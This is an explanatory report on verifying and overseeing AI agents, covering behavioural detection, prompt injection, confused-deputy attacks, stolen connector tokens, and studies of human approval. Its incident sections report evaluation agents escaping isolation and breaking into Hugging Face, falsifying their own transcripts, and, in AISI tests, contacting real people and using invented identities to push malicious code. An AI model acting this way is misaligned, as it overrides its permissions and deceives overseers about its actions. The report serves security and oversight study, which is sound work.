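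Researchers often report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a system accepts impostors as often as it rejects genuine users. In *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics*, Parkinson, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured this rate over eight weeks for recognising people by their typing. In weekly sessions, 85 people typed 40 set passwords four times each. The researchers compared four matching methods, from a simple distance measure to neural networks, and tested them on people whose typing was not in the training data. Equal error rates ranged from 14.6% to 27.2% when the stored profile was current, and from 25.5% to 37.1% when it was seven weeks old. With thresholds that let in only 1% of impostors, the methods rejected 80% to 95% of genuine attempts.

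At an equal error rate of 14.6%, a mismatch is about six times as likely for an impostor as for the real user. If the clerk's typing also fails to match, the odds of a hijacking rise from 1:101 to about 1:17, though they would rise less if the typing profile were stale. An agent can use the mismatch as one piece of evidence, but it shouldn't suspend anyone because of it. Parkinson and colleagues trained their neural networks on modest hardware and regard the results as a minimum for what those designs can achieve, so better systems may exist.

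Phones offer richer signals. *BioMoTouch* (2026), which combines touchscreen readings with motion sensors, reports an equal error rate of 0.27% in its developers' own evaluation. A buyer should ask how long after enrolment the system was tested, because Parkinson and colleagues found that the chance of a wrong decision grew by 1.7 percentage points each week.

### From the laboratory to real use

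Researchers have compared laboratory and field performance most directly for face checks, which are not behavioural but also run continuously. *Continuous Face Authentication on Mobile and Desktop Platforms* (2026) reports that a system rejected none of the genuine users' recordings under controlled conditions but 27 of 121 (22.3%) in natural phone use. A more lenient threshold cut this to 8.3% but raised the average time to lock out an intruder from 9 seconds to 20.

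A perfect score on a small test can also mean little. *A Non-Intrusive Traffic Analysis Framework for Authorization Risk Detection and Coordinated Response* (2026) reports no false positives among 1,000 normal accesses generated by a script, and cautions against applying the figure to real operations. Even if the script had been perfectly realistic, zero errors in 1,000 trials would be statistically compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.3%, which could produce about 3,000 false alerts a day in a system with a million daily sign-ins.

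*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested anomaly detection on a simulated technology company with 200 staff and about 415,000 logged events a day. Behavioural baselines alone found 56% of the attacks but raised 317 false alarms a day, or fewer than one per thousand events. When limited to ten false alarms a day, they found 7%. Under the same limit, a system that combined the baselines with tuned rules, and with records linking people to their devices and accounts, found 71%.

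Canale treats these results as best cases because the simulation supplied complete logs. Detection was much harder in real sign-in logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory (LANL), which contained known break-ins by a red team (testers who act as attackers). The baselines' novelty signals fired 32,000 times a day, largely because ordinary employees often use a machine for the first time.

The share of alerts that prove correct varies widely between deployed systems. *ADR* (2026) describes a system that monitors the sessions of companies' AI agents and alerts human reviewers to suspicious ones. The reviewers judged 34% of the alerts to be real, 17% to be correct but harmless, such as authorised security tests, and 49% to be false. In *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026), customers confirmed 80.1% of 1,088 alerts from a Microsoft detector. The confirmed share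 fell to 72.9% for the first stage of a break-in, which can resemble a harmless unusual sign-in. These are Microsoft's own figures for alerts that customers chose to grade, and they do not show how many attacks the detector missed.

Missing labels can also make a detector look worse than it is. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a fraud case in which a system flagged 466 users, including 81 the platform already knew were fraudsters. Counting only those 81 gives a precision of 17%, but the researchers estimated it at 87% or more after allowing for unlabelled fraud.

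### Whom the signals misread

People change their habits for innocent reasons. *A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns* lists injury and stress among the causes of lower accuracy, and a new phone or a move to night shifts could have the same effect. People who sign in rarely are also harder to recognise. When Wiefling and colleagues set the Telenor system to stop 99% of attackers who imitated the victim's country, daily users had to give extra proof at every fourth sign-in, and people who signed in weekly or less often had to almost every time. An employee returning from months of sick leave could easily be asked for extra proof just as often as those infrequent users.

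For some disabled people, the problem is permanent. Someone with a tremor may type so differently from day to day that no narrow baseline fits her. Someone who dictates text has no typing rhythm to measure, and someone who finds typing painful may paste her password, which *AdaptAuth* lists as a signal. Average error rates can hide this. If a detector wrongly flags 20% of sign-ins by one employee in a hundred and 0.8% of sign-ins by everyone else, its overall false-positive rate is about 1%. Test data may also leave out the hardest cases. Parkinson and colleagues removed attempts in which a participant moved the cursor back to correct something. This was reasonable for their purpose, but people with motor impairments may make such corrections more often. These employees need another way to prove their identity, one that doesn't count against them.

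Shared devices and accounts make it harder to tell what is normal for one person. If six warehouse workers use one computer, its baseline mixes their behaviour, and a colleague who signs in as someone else will look familiar. Two people who share an account from different cities may trigger Microsoft's travel check. Microsoft says this alert can mean that a different user has the same credentials, which is true in this case even though nobody stole them. Missing records also cause false positives, which rose by 64% when Canale removed the inventory that links devices to their owners.

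Earlier flags can also distort later ones. The Telenor researchers tried adding failed sign-in attempts to the risk score to give accounts under attack more protection. But this also raises the score of the owner's genuine sign-ins, and the researchers advise using attack data cautiously or not at all. Microsoft's reports on risky agents include a "confirm safe" option that tells the system to avoid flagging similar activity, so a reviewer who confirms a real attack as safe may hide the next one. An AI agent that gives these verdicts can repeat the same mistake across hundreds of cases before anyone checks.

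Baselines that update themselves can be more accurate, but they carry a similar risk. *Deep Learning Based Behavioral Drift Modeling for Continuous Biometric Authentication* (2026) reports that adapting a typing model cut its equal error rate from 8.82% to 3.77%. But if such a system mistakes a thief for the owner a few times, it may start adapting to the thief's typing.

### Agents that do not behave like their users

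A legitimate agent working in the analyst's browser session would fail a check based on her typing. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) recorded seven AI browsing agents and 56 students as they booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum on a test website. Several agents pasted text or filled in fields directly, and those that pressed keys left only milliseconds between keystrokes. The students typed far more slowly and less evenly. A classifier trained on typing, scrolling and mouse movement distinguished the agents from the students, and from one another, almost perfectly. However, the study covered few agents and tasks, and developers could make their agents imitate human typing.

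Behaviour may therefore show the directory that a visitor is an agent, and perhaps which product it is, but not whether the analyst or a thief sent it, since both might use the same product. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which concerns unapproved agents on company computers, concludes that behaviour is not enough on its own and recommends combining it with evidence of identity. For the suspension agent, that evidence would be the delegated token, which a browser session lacks.

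Agents with their own identity need their own baseline of normal behaviour. Microsoft notes that they can obtain tokens without the device and location signals it uses to judge people. It looks instead for agents that access unfamiliar resources, sign in unusually often, try to reach things they are not authorised to use, or act for a user it already considers risky. A false positive on the analyst can therefore make her agent look risky too. The suspension agent might also look suspicious while doing its job, because each investigation can take it to different records, and a wave of stolen accounts would make it sign in more often. Microsoft supplies a policy that automatically blocks high-risk agents, so the company could lose its suspension agent in the middle of an attack.

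The checks can also miss a real problem. All of Microsoft's detections for agents run after the event, so they cannot stop the first harmful action. An agent that misuses its access while contacting its usual services at its usual pace would probably not trigger the behavioural detections.

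## How do agents come to exceed the access they were meant to have?

An agent can exceed the access its owner intended even when every token it presents is valid, because organisations often grant broader permissions than they intend. This happens in four main ways. An administrator may grant the agent too much access from the start. A person with little authority may get the agent to use its greater authority on their behalf, which security engineers call the "confused deputy" problem. An approval may stay in force after the conditions that justified it have changed. An agent may also overstep its task without an attacker's involvement because doing so helps it finish.

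Incidents often combine these routes, but a different person can prevent each one. An administrator sets the permissions, a designer decides whose requests the agent accepts, the owner of a connection has to cancel it, and whoever writes the task has to state its limits.

### Broad permissions and the confused deputy

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give two everyday examples of excessive access: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the user who asked, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Excess permissions cause no errors, so they are easy to overlook in trials, where somebody would notice and fix a missing permission as soon as the agent failed.

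The agencies' May 2026 guide illustrates the possible consequences with an invented scenario. An organisation lets an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and it reviews those permissions only at deployment. Other agents gradually come to trust the procurement agent's output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and sends it carefully worded requests. The agent changes contracts and approves payments that are off limits to ordinary users. No alert is triggered, and the agent appears in the audit log to be a trusted agent doing its job.

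In this scenario, the broad grant determined how much damage was possible, and the confused deputy problem let an attacker who controlled only a minor tool cause it. If the agent had been able only to draft payments for a finance officer, the attacker could only have created drafts. If the payment system had checked whose authority lay behind each request, taking over the tool would not have been enough to make a payment.

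An attacker can exploit a confused deputy without hacking anything. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives an agent broad write access to files on its computers so that the agent can install software updates. A malicious employee outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to delete the logs, which the employee could not have done directly.

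In both scenarios, the flaw is that the system allows any action the agent may take, no matter who requests it. A stricter system would allow only actions that both the requester and the agent may take. A delegated token makes this possible, but only if the directory checks the permissions of both.

The stricter rule doesn't suit every agent. Employees use the Dayos help-desk agent because they can't reset a forgotten password themselves, so under R ∩ A it couldn't help them. For such an agent, the organisation has to define what each person may ask for. It might let an employee request a reset of her own password but not a colleague's. The suspension agent needs similar rules if it reads help-desk tickets. Otherwise, anyone who can file a ticket about the payroll clerk may be able to get her account suspended.

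### Why reading can lead to action

In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material that the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent wrongly treats the text as an instruction. Unlike the attacker in the procurement scenario, who first had to take over a tool, this attacker may not need to take over anything.

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's tools into retrieval tools, which collect information, and execution tools, which change something. Retrieval creates a risk because the model receives the user's request and the retrieved text together, as one sequence of words, and has no fully reliable way to tell which words carry authority. Anyone who can write something the agent reads can therefore try to influence which execution tool it uses next. The attacker doesn't need an account with the organisation,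 because the agent already has the permissions.

The risk depends on both what an agent reads and what it can do. An agent that reads strangers' emails and can suspend accounts is more dangerous than one limited in either respect. If it could only summarise the emails, it might still mislead its user. If it could suspend accounts but read only numerical records from the directory, an outsider would have little room to plant instructions. Kim and colleagues describe a more general trade-off, in which an agent becomes both more useful and easier to attack as it gains less trusted sources, more sensitive data and more powerful actions.

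To find out whether the clerk is travelling, the suspension agent might search her mailbox for a booking, but a thief who has her account also controls that mailbox. The thief might not need to plant an instruction, because a false booking could persuade the agent that the sign-in was the clerk's. Kim and colleagues list false data as a separate kind of attack, and a filter that looks for hidden instructions would not catch it.

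One survey covers 128 works from 2023 to October 2025, including 51 attack methods and 60 defence methods. It also cites real incidents, such as a prompt injection that reached private code repositories. These counts show that the problem is real and that researchers are working on it, but they don't measure how often an attack succeeds against a given agent.

Success rates also need careful reading. They depend on which tools the agent had, whether the attackers could revise their text after a failure, and how many attempts they made. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

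```
1 − (1 − p)ⁿ
```

An attacker whose attempts each have a 1% chance of success has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. An agent that reads a public inbox might process 100 messages in a morning, so a success rate that looks low in a test can still be too high for an agent that can suspend accounts.

### Approvals that outlast their conditions

A system approves an action based on facts that may later change, such as who holds the credential and what the task is. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn about systems that check permissions once at start-up and then reuse the result. In their example, an attacker takes over a customer-support agent's scheduling component, but the agent keeps relying on stored approvals. It can then make sensitive account changes that should each have required a fresh check.

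The suspension agent's token expires after ten minutes, which limits this problem. Many AI products instead store long-lasting tokens for their customers' accounts so that they can work in the background. The customer approves the connection once, and that approval stays in effect even if the vendor loses control of the tokens. Thieves took such tokens in two recent breaches, neither of which required an AI model to make a bad decision.

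The first involved Drift, an AI chatbot for company websites made by the sales-software firm Salesloft. Customers had connected Drift to services such as Salesforce, where companies keep their customer records. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site for storing code, between March and June 2025. The intruder later entered Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other services. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that the thieves used those tokens to copy large amounts of Salesforce data from 8 August until at least 18 August, without exploiting any flaw in Salesforce.

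Salesloft announced on 20 August that it had detected a security issue. The announcement came 12 days after the first known theft and more than four months after the intruder first got into its GitHub account. In the announcement, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would cancel the old tokens, but did not mention that anyone had stolen them. Eight days later, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Customers who had followed only Salesloft's first advice might still have had other connections open.

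Salesloft had the best chance of noticing the intrusion early, because the intruder added a guest user to its GitHub account. Customers might have noticed a chatbot's connection copying far more records than usual, although the requests used genuine tokens. The Hacker News (2025) reported in August that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. In September, another article in The Hacker News (2025) reported that 22 companies had confirmed an impact. The true total probably lies between these figures, because the first includes organisations that were only possibly exposed and the second includes only companies that admitted an impact. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into its GitHub account.

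In the second case, an employee made the connection. Context.ai made a tool that let AI agents act in a user's other applications. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, was not a Context.ai customer. But according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's settings appear to have let the employee do this without involving an administrator. An attacker stole the resulting token from Context.ai and used it to enter Vercel's Google Workspace, which handles its email and documents.

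From there, the attacker took over the employee's Vercel account and reached internal systems. Vercel (2026) says the attacker read some customers' environment variables, which are settings that often contain passwords and keys for other services. Variables that customers had marked as sensitive were better protected. One employee's consent to an outside tool therefore exposed the secrets of customers who may never have heard of it.

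Context.ai detected and stopped the intrusion into its systems in March 2026 and closed the product. It did not realise that the intruder had probably taken its users' tokens until 19 April, when Vercel gave it information. Trend Micro, a security company, dates the first use of the stolen token at Vercel to March, about three to seven weeks before Context.ai realised this. Vercel says a limited subset of customers was affected and gives no number, but says the wider compromise of the tool may have affected hundreds of users in many organisations.

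Vercel's administrators could have seen the connection in their Google settings if they had looked for it. Okta, which sells identity products and so benefits from concern about this problem, argues that employees connect AI tools to work accounts faster than IT departments can keep track. The Vercel case fits that description. It also combines two routes to excess access, because the employee granted too much and the grant stayed active after there was no longer reason to trust the company that held the token.

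### Agents that overstep without an attacker

An agent can also cause harm when nobody has misled it or stolen its token. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners imagine an agent that is told to keep a system running as much as possible and turns off security updates because they require restarts. Researchers call this specification gaming, meaning that the agent satisfies the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Two incidents in July 2026 showed how far agents might go, though both occurred in tests of hacking ability.

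#### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got around the controls meant to isolate them during ExploitGym, an evaluation in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden value. The agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although no person had directed them to attack it.

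OpenAI had disabled the classifiers that restrict dangerous cyber activity in its products to measure the models' maximum capabilities. The agents also ran without OpenAI's usual system prompts and automatic review. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not plan to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part, but in a test configuration.

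The evaluation launched tens of thousands of agents, and OpenAI meant to keep them apart. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated their behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and about 700 joined the attack. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

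Many of the tasks may have been impossible, but agents rarely gave up. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI sees the attack mainly as an attempt to cheat by looking up solutions, while METR concludes that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many already had the correct flag when they broke into another company's systems, so the break-in did not raise their scores. They wrongly believed that the scorer would reject the flag unless they had obtained it in the intended way.

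Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, but this did not always stop them. In one case, an agent paused to consider whether the attack was authorised, and another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI cites this exchange as an example of agents too readily trusting goals they received from one another. Prompt injection exploits a similar weakness, but in this case the misleading text came from another agent.

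Broad permissions also contributed. OpenAI had given many test runs the same credential for an internal store of software packages. The agents needed it to install software, but it also let them leave files for one another. They used this to set up their first message board in May, without exploiting any flaw. They later exploited several flaws, but they could not have started this way if the credential had only let them download approved packages.

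People had several chances to intervene. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced a monitoring tool's alert to an ExploitGym run that was using the package store as a message board, but the on-call responders advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On 5 July, after the store had failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI took the store offline and made repairs, then resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The leaders of that response did not know how significant the message board was.

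The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's decisive alert came on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended and three days after Hugging Face disclosed it publicly. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) makes the same point more bluntly. The on-call responders in June had a relevant alert and could recommend stopping the run, but they did not correctly interpret what they saw. Gaube and colleagues list correct interpretation among the conditions for effective oversight.

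Agents also looked for ways to alter the transcripts of their own actions, and METR found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined. Even minor changes are a concern for anyone who relies on later review. The investigation itself had limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and let OpenAI redact non-public information. They state that, except where they say otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions.

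#### The UK institute's 122 runs

Days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models of a cyber challenge on two simulated networks. AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

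| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The run counts in the third column were calculated by subtraction from AISI's figures. By these counts, Mythos 5 overstepped in about one run in five, but the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and files on GitHub, and later agents found and used them. A single agent also took most of the actions in one sustained effort. The table therefore gives a poor estimate of how often a fresh agent would behave this way.

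In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance. The behaviour began on 25 July, and nobody had set up live monitoring of the evaluation itself. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving its systems, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

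AISI had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools, and they used it to contact people. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had broken out of their test environment. AISI had not told its agents to avoid contacting people because it did not think models with safety training needed the instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the task description also led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. This does not fully explain the behaviour, since agents also overstepped in some runs with correct instructions. AISI is still unsure how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

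#### From tests to ordinary use

Neither incident shows how often agents fail in real work. Both involved models running without their usual cyber safeguards on tasks that reward breaking into systems, and many of the tasks were very hard or impossible. OpenAI contends that the guardrails in its products would have detected the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is outside testing. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. That count doesn't give a failure rate either without the total number of runs.

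Some of the conditions do occur in ordinary offices, where a company can give an agent a task it can't complete, forget to state a limit, or let many agents share one credential. An office agent may also need less ingenuity to cause harm, because it already holds the permissions. Suppose a manager tells the suspension agent to resolve every suspicious sign-in before the day shift arrives, and 40 cases remain that can't be resolved from the records. Suspending all 40 accounts would satisfy the instruction, and the agent's token would allow it.

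## Can a person who approves each action catch the wrong ones?

A person who must approve each of an agent's actions will catch some of the wrong ones, but in recent experiments reviewers approved between 24% and 86% of the actions they should have refused. How many a reviewer catches depends largely on what each request shows, how many requests came before it, and how well the reviewer knows the work.

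Supporters of prior approval argue that a person adds context, takes responsibility and can refuse. For example, the night-shift analyst may know that the payroll team is at a conference. She will have to answer for a wrongful suspension, and she can click "deny".

The argument about context is partly right. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use a web-browsing agent. The employees' idea of a correct result was often subjective and changed as they worked, so the agent could not have judged its own success without them. But people don't always use their context well. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) cites evidence that US judges often override risk scores that favour release, and that many treat Black defendants more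 harshly than white defendants with the same score.

Making the analyst responsible gives the clerk someone to complain to, but it doesn't improve the analyst's decision. The power to refuse an action helps only if the analyst has time to work out whether to refuse it.

### How many people the alerts would need

The detector in the earlier example could run at a low or a high threshold. Suppose the company has five analysts who work a combined 40 hours a day, and they spend two minutes on each alert, which is enough to read a sign-in history but not to phone the clerk.

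| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts a day | 10,098 | about 180 |
| Review time at two minutes each | 337 hours | 6 hours |
| Eight-hour shifts needed | 42 | less than 1 |
| Time per alert if five analysts review them all | 14 seconds | 13 minutes |

At the low threshold, the five analysts can properly review 1,200 alerts. If they take them in random order, they will reach about 12 of the 99 hijackings that the detector caught, and will still have 8,898 alerts to review when the next day's arrive. At the high threshold, they can review all 180 alerts, including all 80 hijackings. The team therefore finds more hijackings at the high threshold, even though the detector misses more. Reviewing the highest-scoring alerts first would also help at the low threshold, but this amounts to raising the threshold.

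The company could instead have the agent investigate every alert and ask for approval only before suspending someone. The queue would be much shorter, but the analysts would never see the hijackings that the agent had dismissed as harmless.

An agent's accuracy is also a poor guide to how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

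*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents acting faster than people can review their actions, and warns that this can happen unnoticed long before anything fails. If the five analysts cleared all 10,098 alerts at 14 seconds each, a manager who looked only at the number of closed cases would think they had done excellent work that day.

### What reviewers catch in experiments

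Claude Code is an Anthropic agent that writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. Its users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August 2026, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high acceptance rate does not show that users were wrong to accept. If 97% of the requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would also accept 97%. Anthropic suspects that many users click by reflex. Part of its evidence is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, but they might reject a safe plan just because they prefer another approach.

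In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier, which can approve or block actions in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

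Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify making the classifier the default. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. The decline over a session is consistent with fatigue, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Some wrong actions are much harder to recognise than a dangerous command. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file and ask to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

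In one study, 80 volunteers each made 12 approval decisions using one of four screens. Half of the decisions were on requests that broke the user's restrictions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Also the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's restrictions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
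| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last screen's benefit over the log was 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this is uncertain because the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, and Hossain and colleagues had not registered their analysis in advance. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people let through 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen. Even with the barest screen, people took a median of 16 seconds, longer than the five analysts would have for each alert at the low threshold.

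Reviewers who have more time can still miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. When the faulty code passed the visible checks, participants found and fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on the tasks where they missed a defect and 10.8 minutes on those where they caught it. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. A manager therefore can't rely on an analyst's confidence to tell which suspensions need another look.

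These experiments used volunteers, paid testers and short tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial tasks and that research on how people oversee AI in real settings is only beginning.

### Automation bias, habit and loss of skill

Automation bias can cause what Green calls errors of omission and commission. An analyst makes an omission error if she leaves a stolen account open because the agent raised no alarm. She makes a commission error if she suspends a clerk on the agent's advice even though the clerk's travel booking is on the screen. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a 2017 meta-analysis in which wrong advice from medical decision-support systems raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%.

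The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work. If reviewers can approve a suspension with one click but must write a reason to refuse it, they will probably approve too many suspensions.

Professionals may be less prone to automation bias than these results suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four had experts do tasks that fitted their jobs, while several of the nine used online workers with little stake in the answer. However, *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove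 the effect.

Approval fatigue can affect even people who don't trust the agent. After the fortieth prompt, they may just want to finish the job. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt told them too little to decide. For example, the command `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever the script contains.

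Many users therefore stop reviewing. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. If the analyst has approved 100 suspensions in a row, the company shouldn't treat this as consent for the agent to carry out the next 100 alone.

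Reviewers may also lose the skills they need over time. In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing agents wears down the attention and judgement that oversight requires. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", which holds that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over. Much of their evidence comes from older automation and from users' own accounts.

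Skill seems to matter. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference. An analyst who spends two years only approving suspensions may forget how to investigate one, and a new colleague may never learn. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and preserving their expertise.

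### When human approval excuses a flawed system

Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm even when everyone complies. He examined 41 policy documents on government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require officials to keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" oversight.

He objects that people can't reliably do what these policies ask. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having an official sign each one. Officials with real discretion often override the algorithm in the wrong cases. Policies on meaningful oversight assume reviewers will understand the algorithm and not rely on it too much, but explanations can increase people's trust in wrong advice, and automation bias persists after training.

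Green's second objection is therefore that people who believe a human check makes an algorithm safe will accept algorithms they would otherwise have rejected. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, the judge's discretion is unlikely to remove the errors and biases that worried the court.

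Human oversight can also move blame to the wrong people. Detroit police arrested an innocent man after a false match by a facial recognition system. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the investigators, because they had chosen to put the system into use.

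COMPAS and the Detroit system are classifiers, but a company could use an agent in the same way. Managers could set the low threshold and employ five analysts to approve the agent's actions. If the clerk complained about her suspension, the managers could blame the analyst who had 14 seconds to consider it.

Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm in writing before they use it, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and agencies could not use the algorithm without approval.

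One reply is that people fail at oversight under bad conditions, which organisations can change. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* agrees that vague requirements are risky, but argues that its four conditions show when oversight is useful and could make Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight, more precise. Some evidence supports the view that conditions matter. Experts doing their own work show less automation bias, and in the UK AI Security Institute's incident, a software maintainer who knew his own project refused an agent's malicious code. Green himself cites a study in which child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and he calls the upper limit of human oversight an open empirical question.

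Another reply is that most of his examples involve predictions, such as whether someone will be arrested again, which nobody can verify at the time. But the analyst can call the clerk and ask whether she signed in.

Neither reply answers Green's point about accountability. Even a perfect reviewer would only correct individual errors, and her success would make it harder to argue that the organisation should not use the system at all.

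### Designs that might help

The simplest way to reduce fatigue is to ask for approval less often. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that always blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. The gate sorts actions by impact and reversibility, much as Dayos sorts its help-desk tickets.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent that attempted 18 actions over a simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. In a second group, an AI model allowed eight harmless actions and people reviewed only the other ten. They blocked 53.9% of the seven. Fewer prompts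 saved effort but did not make people stricter, although 18 prompts may be too few to cause much fatigue.

A third group wrote its own rules in advance and blocked only about 40%. These participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved two thirds of the requests that went too far. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, so the comparison is weaker than in a fully randomised trial.

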